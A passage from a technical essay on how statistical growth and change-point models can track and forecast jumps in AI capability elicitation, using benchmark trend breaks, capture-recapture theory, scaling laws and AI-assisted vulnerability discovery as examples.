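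| Unsupported | Never succeed | Add new information or tools | Total shift at any budget |

Tail reweighting and barrier crossing can start from the same observed success rate. Suppose a solution needs five steps in a row, and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. A full attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the same rate as a task that depends on one very unlikely guess. But if a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, the model needs only about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. Training that rewards only correct final answers would almost never have a success to reinforce, while search with a step checker would find one quickly.

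Li and Liu report no experiments and say that accessible support has no unique estimator. To test their distinction between elicitation and creation, evaluators would have to set a sampling budget in advance and sample the base model up to that limit. A later gain on a task would count as elicitation if the base model had solved the task within the budget, and as creation at that budget if it had not.

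Evaluators can put a lower bound on how much training raised a model's success rate, which is more precise than saying that training sped up discovery or made a new task solvable. If the base model fails a task 256 times in a row, its success rate is below about 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the trained model then succeeds half the time, evaluators can say that training raised the rate at least 43-fold, but not that the base model was incapable of the task.

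A second test is based on a comparison that Li and Liu recommend. Researchers would sample the base model repeatedly, fine-tune a copy of it on its own correct answers, and compare that copy with the version trained by reinforcement learning. If the two solve the same tasks, the gain from reinforcement learning probably came from selecting good answers that the base model already produced.

### Lucky guesses and the choice of tasks

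With hundreds of attempts, a model can get the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model's wrong answers are probably more varied than a trained model's, so guessing would tend to favor the base model at large k. That could produce a crossing even if training had lost no real solutions.

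To address this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On the grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. They had already removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems as too easy to guess, and the curves showed much the same pattern as before.

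They also found similar curves on coding problems, where lucky guesses are rare, so guessing doesn't seem to explain the overall pattern. But the AIME check covers only six or seven problems per model, too few to reveal much about small differences between the curves.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solves 96 percent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, which leaves 19 problems that training could make solvable. AIME 2024 has more unsolved problems but only 30 in total, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. A good test needs many tasks that the base model fails even after a long search, and some of those tasks should require several dependent steps. Zhai and colleagues' bridge questions are closer to such a test than most math benchmarks, but the base model had already solved 77 of the 100.

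### Is the retrained model still the same system?

Reasoning training replaces the model's weights, so one could reasonably end the base model's curve when training begins and start a new one for the trained model, with its own total and rates. On AIME 2024, the new curve in Yue and colleagues' experiment would end at 19 problems instead of 23.

If the count instead carries over from the old weights to the new, it stays at 23 because the trained model solved nothing new. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, the combined count on bridge questions rises from 77 to 82, while the trained model alone solves 81.

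The combined count makes sense when the base weights are public, since anyone can use both versions. If a company offers only the trained model, the new curve is more relevant to what its customers can do.

Continuing the count also requires limiting what training may add. With enough worked solutions from a stronger model, people could teach the base model many tasks it had no realistic chance of solving before. The reachable total would then depend on the stronger model as much as on the model being tested. Evaluators could allow training only on the model's own attempts, or set a fixed budget for outside data and computing power. Under the first rule, Cai and colleagues' gains wouldn't count toward the base model's total, but Zhai and colleagues' would.

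## How soon after a jump can it be detected and the new curve fitted?

Evaluators can often tell within a day that a new method has changed the curve. Estimating how many more tasks the method will uncover takes much longer, because a burst of discoveries looks almost the same at first whether it will last a week or several months. If nobody recorded when the change happened, detecting it is also harder.

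### Testing for a change on a known date

Evaluators who introduce a new scaffold know the date, so they can compare later finds with the old curve's predictions. In the baseline example, about five faults remain on day 60, and testers expect to find 0.24 faults the next day. If nothing had changed, they would find two or more that day only 2.5 percent of the time, so finding two is reasonable evidence of a change.

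The table extends this to longer waits, assuming the old curve is exactly right. The second column gives the smallest count that would be reached less than 5 percent of the time without a change. The last two columns give the chance of reaching that count after each of the two jumps in the earlier example, a rise in the total from 100 to 160 and a fourfold rise in the detection rate.

| Days since the change | Finds needed | Chance if the total rises | Chance if the rate rises |
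|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 82% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | over 99% | 39% |
| 10 | 5 | over 99% | 43% |
| 20 | 7 | over 99% | 22% |

A total shift of this size is easy to notice. But testers who check only once are more likely than not to miss the rate shift, whichever day they choose. It is harder to notice on day 20 than on day 10, because by then the faster method has run out of faults, while the old one would have kept finding a few. So the best evidence of a late rate shift is a burst of finds that soon stops.

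Since the days here stand for effort, evaluators who can run ten days' worth of attempts overnight could have their answer by morning.

### Searching for an unknown date

Analysts who work from published scores often don't know when a change happened, so they have to estimate the change-point τ along with everything else. Ordinary significance tests don't work in this case. In the usual test, analysts fit the data with and without an extra parameter, then check whether the fit improves by more than a threshold that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time. This works when "no change" means only that the extra parameter has a particular value, and all the other parameters keep their meaning.

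In the two-rate model, there is no change if b2 = b1. The curve is then the same for every τ, so τ has no true value to estimate. There is also no change if τ falls after the end of the record, and then b2 could be any number. When there is no change, an analyst who searches for the best τ finds the date at which random variation most resembles a change, and the resulting improvement in fit is the largest among all the dates tried.

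Suppose testers find faults at a steady rate of 0.25 a day. The chance that they find two or more on a day chosen in advance is 2.6 percent, but the chance that this happens on at least one day in a 30-day month is 55 percent. An analyst who picks out the busiest day and tests it as if it had been chosen in advance would therefore get a false alarm in most months.

Robert Davies analyzed the general problem in 1977, and Donald Andrews published critical values for unknown change-points in 1993. These values are higher than the ordinary ones and depend on how much of the record the analyst searches. Alternatively, the analyst can simulate many records from the no-change curve, find the best change-point in each, and accept the one in the real record only if its improvement in fit exceeds that of 95 percent of the simulated ones.

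The number of changes may also be unknown. In *Bayes and empirical Bayes changepoint problems*, Lian (2018) points out that the number of parameters then isn't fixed, so traditional likelihood theory doesn't directly apply. Lian prefers a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to each possible set of change-points and updates those probabilities using the data.

### A Bayesian search for change-points

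*On Modeling Change Points in Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Ruggeri and Sivaganesan, 2005) develops Bayesian methods for repairable systems. It mainly uses a power-law curve, m(t) = Mt^β, where M is the expected number of failures by time 1. Failures become rarer over time if β is below 1 and more frequent if it is above 1.

One of their models allows changes only at failures, which suits software because a failure often leads to a repair. Each failure has a switch that, when on, lets β take a sizable step at that point. Otherwise, β barely moves. In their examples, each switch starts with a 50 percent chance of being on.

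Another model allows changes at any time. The number of change-points, k, has a Poisson prior truncated at a maximum well below the number of failures. The model places the change-points by drawing 2k + 1 random points over the record and keeping every second one, which makes very short segments unlikely. Each segment has its own M and β. This model seems to suit elicitation better, since a new method can arrive at any time, not just when a model solves a task.

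No simple formula gives the resulting probabilities, so they used reversible-jump sampling, following earlier work by Green. The program starts with one possible history of the system and repeatedly proposes an edit, which can change M and β in one segment or move, add or delete a change-point. It accepts or rejects each edit at random, with a probability that depends on how well the edited history fits the data and how plausible it was before the data were seen. A correction allows for moves between histories with different numbers of parameters. After many steps, the share of steps spent on histories with two change-points estimates the probability that there were two.

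Both models were tested on a simulated record in which β rose from 0.7 to 2 at the 11th failure. The model that allows changes only at failures gave a probability of 0.94 to a change at that failure and no more than 0.14 to a change at any other. The model that allows changes at any time gave a probability of 0.71 to two change-points, 0.24 to three, and effectively zero to one, the true number.

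Ruggeri and Sivaganesan explain that the simulated failures happened to include a second, temporary change. This is plausible, because their other estimates also shift briefly around the fourth failure. But an evaluator with real data couldn't know that one of the two changes was due to chance. A few successes that come close together by chance could look like a short-lived improvement in the method.

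Their aircraft engine data show that a short record can leave the number of changes uncertain. The engine failed 13 times, seven of them in the first 731 hours and the other six over the next 3,865. Under the any-time model, the posterior probability was 0.61 for no change, 0.30 for one change and 0.09 for two. The data had shifted these probabilities a lot, since under the prior the expected number of changes was about four and the probability of no change was less than 2 percent.

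The result also depends on the choice of curve and priors. A single power law with β below 1 can fit lengthening gaps between failures without a change point. Each extra segment adds two parameters with wide priors, so a model with more segments gets a high probability only if it fits considerably better. Finding "probably no change" from 13 events is therefore weak evidence that there was no change.

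They also analyzed a well-known record of coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. Assuming exactly one change, they estimated that it happened around March 1892, with a 95 percent interval from April 1886 to June 1896. Their published probabilities for the number of changes are unreliable because they add up to 1.09 rather than 1.

Siems (2019), in *Bayesian Changepoint Analysis*, notes that the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 roughly coincides with the change. But the interval includes both the Act and the eight years after it, so even with decades of data on either side, the record alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

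### Estimating how much is left to find

After a jump, the first few days of data mainly reveal the new intensity, which is the detection rate multiplied by the number of tasks remaining. Let R be the expected number remaining just after the change. The expected number found in the next t days is R(1 − exp(−b2t)), and when b2t is small this is approximately

b2R·t·(1 − b2t/2).

The first part depends only on the product b2R. The detection rate appears separately only in the last factor, which stays close to 1 until evaluators have found a noticeable share of the remaining tasks. The table shows three situations in which evaluators initially find two tasks a day.

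| Tasks remaining | Detection rate | Found after 1 day | Found after 5 days | Found after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 8.8 | 31.1 |
| 65 | 0.031 | 1.97 | 9.3 | 39.2 |

After one day, the cases of 5, 40 and 65 remaining tasks are indistinguishable. After five days, five finds would still be consistent with either 5 or 40 tasks having remained. By day 30, the 5-task case is obvious because discoveries stopped weeks earlier. The 40-task and 65-task cases are still hard to tell apart, because their expected counts differ by eight and each count has a standard deviation of about six.

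Standard likelihood theory gives a rough idea of how long a useful estimate takes. If T is the time since the change and x = b2T, the variance of the estimate of R is approximately

R · (1 − e^(−x) − x²e^(−x)) / ((1 − e^(−x))² − x²e^(−x)).

For 40 remaining tasks and a detection rate of 0.05, the standard error is about 165 after five days, 55 after ten, 18 after twenty and 10 after thirty. The approximation is poor for the shortest periods, but a five-day error four times the true number of tasks is a good sign that the data contain almost no information about that number. The error falls to a quarter of the true value only by day 30, when the evaluators would already have found 31 of the 40 tasks.

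An analyst can get an answer sooner by assuming that the new method left the detection rate at 0.05, which cuts the standard error after five days from 165 to 13. But if the rate had risen to 0.4 and only five tasks remained, the analyst would see about four finds in five days, on average, and wrongly conclude that roughly 20 tasks had remained. Evaluators could instead measure the new rate on tasks that the old method had already solved, but those are probably easier than the rest.

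### The 2024 break in Epoch AI's index

Analysts have had to find changes after the fact in published trends in AI capability, but these trends don't follow a fixed system as it improves. Each point is usually the best model available at the time, so the trend combines the effects of new models and new elicitation methods. A break shows that the combined pace changed, but not how much of the change came from elicitation.

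The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 possible dates tried, the best fit puts the breakpoint at April 8, 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

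The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for when it did. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave a 90 percent interval of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The broken line also scored better than a single straight line on two criteria that penalize extra parameters, by 5.2 points on the Akaike criterion and 3.4 on the Bayesian one.

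However, this comparison counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, even though the analysts searched thousands of dates for it. Counting it as two, though not a proper correction, would cut the advantage on the Bayesian criterion from 3.4 to about 0.6. The result therefore depends on how heavily one penalizes the search.

The scores look more like a pause followed by a jump than a simple change of pace. The record rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose 15 points by December 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, and another 12 over the next eleven months. A continuous line can fit a jump only by starting to climb before it happens. This may be why the whole interval falls before the September 2024 release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the data.

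A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), did not require the lines to meet. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, fitting each curve to early data and testing its predictions on later data. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. These lines showed a one-off jump in performance and then progress two to three times as fast.

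Of these trend analyses, this one comes closest to a change-point for a new elicitation method, because it splits the data by model type rather than by a date chosen to improve the fit. It still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because developers began using more computing power at answer time and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

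The fourth measure, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which may hide the improvement. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

### How long did it take to notice?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noticed signs of a change sooner. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024." According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the suggestion rested on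 only six data points.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave the first firmer estimate in January 2026. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Either a break or gradual acceleration would produce this pattern. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of research behind the index, similarly notes that its own method assumes a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous.

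Part of the new estimate also comes from a change in the test. METR had expanded its task set from 170 to 228, and on the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched evaluation software, and two of the five models compared on the old tasks did significantly better with the old software. METR attributes only a small part of the revised estimates to this switch.

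The table shows when each faster trend seems to have begun and when researchers recognized it. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, which measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks.

| Series | Estimated start of faster trend | When researchers recognized it |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 2024 | Tentatively in March 2025, more firmly in January 2026 |
| Epoch AI index | April 2024 | Late 2025 |
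| AISI cyber time horizon | Late 2024 | February 2026 internally, May 2026 publicly |

A delay of most of a year is roughly what the noise in Epoch AI's index would produce. The record scores typically lie almost 3 points from the fitted lines, and the new trend diverges from the old one by about 7 points a year, so the gap takes about ten months to reach twice the usual scatter. Testing adds to the delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, warns that some may come well after a model's release and that METR may skip some models.

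Analysts can detect a change sooner if they accept more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. The method usually detected the doubling within two to three months when all models sped up and the noise was moderate. But in simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. If analysts initially put the chance of a real acceleration at 20 percent, an alarm would raise it to only about 40 percent, even if the method never missed a real acceleration.

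On the real data, the method estimated a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold increase in pace. This was just below the threshold of 2 that the researchers had set for an acceleration.

The agreement between METR and Epoch AI is weaker evidence of a 2024 acceleration than it seems. A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the acceleration in both series could come from a shared measurement problem, because the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what models can do. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis suggests a related concern, because the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

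### AISI's moving estimates

AISI controls elicitation more tightly than the other two series do. It gives every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time. Under these limits, the results understate what the models can do, but results from different dates are easier to compare.

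Even so, the estimated pace changed quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a doubling time of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. The February figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and AISI doesn't give a starting date for the earlier one. The two may therefore describe different periods, so the change doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over the winter. Leaving out any one model gives a February doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for that estimate.

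Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen other cyber benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 but GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead, and two points that disagree this much can't establish a new slope.

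New data can also have little effect on a fitted trend. When AISI recalculated METR's doubling time for software tasks since late 2024, adding Mythos Preview shortened it only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. An analyst who waits for the trend to move could miss a jump that is obvious from how far the latest model is above the line.

More models would help, but AISI is also running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise describes its expanded task set as nearly saturated. A model that already solves the longest tasks can't score much higher, so without harder tasks a continuing acceleration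 would look like a jump followed by a plateau.

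## What can data gathered before a jump say about it?

Measuring a jump requires data collected after it. On day 60 of the baseline example, evaluators have 95 solved tasks and no new method yet, so they have only the old curve. It is a good guide to the old method, but it doesn't depend on the size of the next jump.

### What the likelihood contains

An analyst fits a growth curve using its likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed record. Suppose testing has run for T days, the change-point τ is still in the future, and testers have found n faults at times t1 to tn. For a Poisson process, the likelihood is the product of the intensities at those times, multiplied by exp(−m(T)), which accounts for the stretches without finds. The intensity before the change is a1b1·exp(−b1t), so the logarithm of the likelihood is

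n·ln(a1b1) − b1(t1 + … + tn) − a1(1 − exp(−b1T)).

The probability of data gathered before the jump depends on a1 and b1, but not on a2 and b2, the total and rate after the change. The data are therefore exactly as probable under a model in which the next method adds no tasks as under one in which it adds 60 or 6,000.

A Bayesian analysis has the same limitation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible addition by the likelihood of the pre-jump data. Since that likelihood is the same for every possible addition, the probabilities don't change. An analyst who expects 60 more tasks, give or take 20, will still expect that after 60 or 600 days of pre-jump data.

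Data gathered before the jump can change the estimate of the addition if the analyst ties the addition to a quantity measured in those data. For example, if the analyst assumes that a new method will raise the total by 60 percent, a better estimate of a1 also gives a better estimate of the addition. But the 60 percent is still an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

The record contains a little information about timing, because the jump time τ hasn't come yet. If new methods arrived at random every 20 days on average, there would be only a 5 percent chance of going 60 days without one. So evaluators have some evidence against very frequent jumps, but they can't rule out a jump tomorrow.

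### Tasks that leave no trace

The tasks fall into two groups, those the current method can solve and those it can't. In the example where the total rises from 100 to 160, the first group has 100 tasks and the second has 60. The current method is certain to solve none of the second group, however large that group is, so the group's size doesn't affect the likelihood of the data gathered before the jump.

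More testing with the old method doesn't help. By day 120, evaluators would expect only 0.25 tasks in the first group to remain unsolved. They would have an excellent estimate of what the old method can do, but it would still be 60 tasks short of what the next method makes possible. A confidence interval for a wouldn't account for this gap, because it covers only errors in estimating the old total.

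If the tasks in the second group have tiny detection rates instead of zero, the record contains slightly more information. With a detection rate of one in a million per day for each task, the chance of solving none of them in 60 days is 99.6 percent for 60 tasks, 70 percent for 6,000 and under 3 percent for 60,000. But even if evaluators knew that none of their finds came from this group, they could put an upper bound only on the number of tasks multiplied by the detection rate. Here that product is probably below 0.05 a day, which could mean 60 tasks with a rate of 0.0008 or 60,000 with a rate a thousand times lower. Evaluators can therefore be fairly sure, without knowing how many of these tasks there are, that the old method will solve few of them next month.

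Evaluators know which of a benchmark's tasks remain unsolved, which gives them a big advantage over testers of a program with unknown faults. If 95 of a benchmark's 200 tasks are solved, no method can add more than 105.

Evaluators can also read the failed attempts. If the agent failed 30 tasks because it had no browser, they have good reason to expect a gain from adding one. The growth curve leaves this information out because it counts only successes. But failed attempts probably give much less warning of a technique that nobody has thought of yet.

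### When every task has its own success rate

So far the argument has assumed that all reachable tasks have the same detection rate. If the rates vary, even the number of tasks the old method can reach is uncertain. Biologists have the same problem when they estimate animal populations by capture-recapture. They trap animals on several occasions, mark and release them, and use the numbers caught once, twice and so on to estimate how many they never caught. In elicitation, tasks correspond to animals and attempts correspond to trapping occasions.

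Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of how capture chances vary can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes. Even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't show which model is right, so the population size is not identifiable.

The trouble can arise even when no animal is nearly impossible to catch. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, considered requiring every animal to have at least some minimum chance of capture. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives a counterexample, the first pair in this table, in which every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught over the whole study.

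| Trapping occasions | Assumed capture chances on each occasion | Predicted unseen animals per 100 seen |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Spread evenly from 0.9 to 76 percent | 22 |
| 6 | Three groups, at 16, 45 and 69 percent | 15 |
| 5 | Logit-normal distribution | 83 |
| 5 | Beta distribution | 156 |

The first two rows imply the same pattern of captures. The last two imply patterns so similar that it would take an enormous sample to distinguish them, yet one row predicts almost twice as many unseen animals as the other.

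This happens because the relative numbers of animals caught once, twice and so on, up to T times, depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^T, where p is an animal's chance of capture on each occasion. Multiplying all of those averages by the same constant changes how many animals go unseen but not the relative numbers caught. Adding impossible tasks to a benchmark does this. Adding 60 to a benchmark of 100 possible tasks, for example, multiplies every average by 0.625. Link also constructs a distribution without any impossible cases that has the same effect for up to nine occasions. With nine occasions, an analyst who wrongly assumed that capture chances were evenly spread would predict only 58 percent of the true number unseen.

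Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the population size can become identifiable again if the analyst assumes a particular family of distributions. This is true, but the analyst must then choose the family, and rarely has a good reason to prefer a beta distribution to a logit-normal one. The last two rows of the table show how much the result can depend on that choice.

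Short forecasts are much safer. A task solved exactly once in T attempts is equally likely to have been solved on any of them, so the expected number of tasks first solved on the last attempt is the expected number solved exactly once, divided by T. The expected number first solved on the next attempt is slightly lower. This holds for any distribution of success rates across tasks, provided that attempts are independent and each task's rate stays the same.

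Evaluators can therefore use an old curve to predict what the old method will find soon. If they assume how the success rates are distributed, they can also estimate the total that method will eventually find. But they can't determine the total under all future methods from assumptions about the old method's rates alone.

### Why lower bounds survive

Link later wrote that, without strong assumptions, capture data reveal "essentially nothing" about the number unseen. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, calls this too pessimistic, because analysts can still estimate a lower bound. If f1 is the number of individuals caught exactly once in T occasions and f2 is the number caught exactly twice, the expected number never caught is at least about

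((T − 1)/(2T)) · f1²/f2.

If many individuals are caught once and few are caught twice, many must be hard to catch, and some of those will never have been caught. The bound is exact when every individual has the same chance of capture. If the chances vary, more hard-to-catch individuals are missed than the bound implies, so it is usually an underestimate.

Mao illustrates this with an epidemiological record of 187 people observed once, 56 observed twice and 28 observed three times. The formula gives at least 208 unseen people. Models with two groups of people match all three counts exactly but predict 209, 234, 263 or 297 unseen people. The data provide no upper bound, because there could always have been more people who were even harder to observe.

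For elicitation, suppose evaluators make ten attempts at each of 200 tasks. They solve 110 tasks at least once, including 12 exactly once and 6 exactly twice. The formula then estimates that the current method could solve at least about 11 more tasks. The upper bound is 90 because the list has only 90 other tasks, not because of the pattern of successes.

The figure of 11 is an estimate, so evaluators should calculate a lower confidence limit. They should also watch for lucky guesses. If half of the 12 tasks solved once were solved by luck, the other six would imply only about three more reachable tasks.

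The lower bound also holds after a jump, as long as the old method's tasks still count. If at least 121 tasks are reachable now, at least 121 will be reachable after a better method appears. An upper bound of 121 that was correct for the old method could become false, because the better method may reach more tasks.

Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that the model's parameters are identifiable under a likelihood that isn't conditional on the number of individuals observed, but that the resulting estimate of the unseen share converges to the sharpest lower bound that the data support. An analyst should therefore read this estimate as a minimum.

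### Old faults and new search methods

Software security has real examples of growth curves that ended before a new method arrived. For *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They collected vulnerability reports from May 1998 to November 2005 and traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period.

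Reports of those old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The researchers tried seven growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data and predicted acceptably. It estimated that the expected number of reports fell from 0.051 to 0.024 a day and that people had found 67.6 percent of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave about 42 to find. The percentage is hard to interpret because the model sets no upper limit on the total number of vulnerabilities.

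Ozment and Schechter warn that they couldn't measure how hard people were searching for vulnerabilities or how skilled the searchers were. They also counted closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as a single data point, which keeps the data points independent, as the models require. But they note that such clusters can come from a new way of finding vulnerabilities, so combining them can hide the jumps that a change-point model would need to detect.

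Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable over time.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 7, 2026) described Anthropic's new model as strikingly good at computer security tasks. The model had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, among other faults. The OpenBSD fault dates from about 1998 or 1999, so it may have entered the code just after the version that Ozment and Schechter started from. Even so, it had gone unnoticed for nearly all of the period that the two studies covered.

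This find is consistent with the 2006 curve, which allowed for dozens of undiscovered vulnerabilities. The older methods might still have found this one eventually, and the same is true of a 16-year-old fault that the model found in the video software FFmpeg. VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic, that fuzzers, automated tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, had run the faulty code 5 million times without triggering the fault. If those runs were independent, the chance of triggering it was probably below about one in 1.7 million per run. This is strong evidence that the fuzzers' detection rate for the fault was very low, but it doesn't show that the rate was zero.

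Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" accompanying Anthropic's announcement. Anecdotes can show that old faults survived years of testing but not how many did, especially when a company chooses the examples from its own product.

The data for Firefox are better. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in the browser in every month of 2025, averaging 21.5. The counts varied about as much as a steady Poisson process would predict, so an analyst at the end of the year could reasonably have forecast between 13 and 31 fixes for any month of 2026. According to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April as in the previous two*, Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, almost twenty times the 2025 average.

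Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mythos Preview and other AI models with helping to find an unprecedented number of hidden bugs. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years, so they were present throughout 2025, when the monthly counts stayed flat. Mozilla says that only a few months earlier, AI-generated security reports to open-source projects were known mostly as "unwanted slop", so the earlier record of AI bug-hunting would also have been a poor guide to the jump.

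The Firefox jump was partly visible before April. Mozilla fixed 61 bugs in February and 76 in March, so by late March an analyst would have known that something had changed, though probably not that April's count would be over five times March's. These counts measure fixes per month rather than bugs found per unit of effort. Some of the increase presumably came from searching much more, and the counts don't show how many of the bugs would eventually have been found by older methods.

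A curve can also flatten and rise again without any known change of method. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*, examined 218 projects in which paid online workers submitted bug reports. In 19 of them, the number of distinct bugs stopped rising for a noticeable stretch and then climbed steeply again. Crowdworkers bring different devices and skills, so a worker who joins late may have the same effect as a small change of method. Anyone who took the flat stretch in those projects for a ceiling would have missed many bugs.

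### Scaling laws with breaks

Researchers who predict how AI performance changes with scale have run into the same limit. A neural scaling law relates a model's performance to a quantity such as the number of training examples, usually as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, use a curve that can bend from one straight line to another. With one break, and with the letters changed to avoid confusion with a and b, it is

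y = L + K·x^(−s)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf).

Here x is the scale and y is a measure such as the error rate. L is the value that y approaches at very large scales, K sets the height of the curve, and s is its initial slope. The break is at d, c is the change in slope there, and f controls how gradual the break is.

Well before the break, x/d is small and the last factor is close to 1, so the data contain little information about c, and the amount depends on f. Suppose c is 1 and the largest model so far is at a tenth of the scale of the break. If f is 1, the break has already lowered the last factor by 9 percent, which might be detectable in good data. If f is 0.1, the reduction is only about one part in 100 billion. A change-point in a growth model is a perfectly sharp break, the limit as f approaches 0, so data gathered before it contain no information about it.

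Caballero and colleagues compared their curve with four others on existing benchmarks, and theirs extrapolated best on 69 percent of the vision tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks. However, unless they note otherwise, the data in their graphs already include the region around a break. Like most tests of change-point models, those graphs therefore show only that the curve can predict what follows a break once the break has begun to appear in the data.

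"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" tests the limit of such predictions with small models trained to add four-digit numbers. Their error begins to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Although each data point averaged more than 1,000 training runs, the rest of the curve could be predicted only if the data included models trained on at least 720 examples. Even simulated data with no noise had to include points up to 415, almost exactly at the break. The paper concludes that there is currently no way to predict performance past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

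Earlier data can become useful once the break has happened. Caballero and colleagues give examples in which only one of the points used to fit the curve came after the largest break. One point can't determine a curve, but together with the earlier points it was enough for an accurate prediction. In elicitation, the curve from before a jump could help similarly, because evaluators can use it to estimate how many of the first finds after the jump would have been made with the old method anyway.

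*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects that methods like this one give a single best curve even though such predictions are inherently uncertain. It proposes a Bayesian method that gives a range of possible outcomes, to help people decide, for example, whether more training data would be worth the cost. A range represents the uncertainty better than a single curve, but if a sharp break lies beyond the data, the width of the range depends on how common and how large the analyst assumed such breaks to be. Those assumptions would have to come from other evidence, such as earlier jumps or other projects.

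## Can past jumps be used to forecast the next one?

The likelihood of the old curve doesn't depend on what happens after a jump, so forecasting the jump requires other information. Ideally, the method already exists and evaluators can try it on a few tasks. If they can't try it, they may know how it affected another model's performance. Otherwise, they have only a list of past jumps, most of which involved other methods.

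### Methods that exist but haven't been applied

Engineers who test military equipment often save their repairs until the test is over, so the test data come from a system that is about to change. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013), from an information center of the US Defense Department, advises against extrapolating a growth curve when it fits badly because the configuration kept changing, and suggests that managers use a projection method instead.

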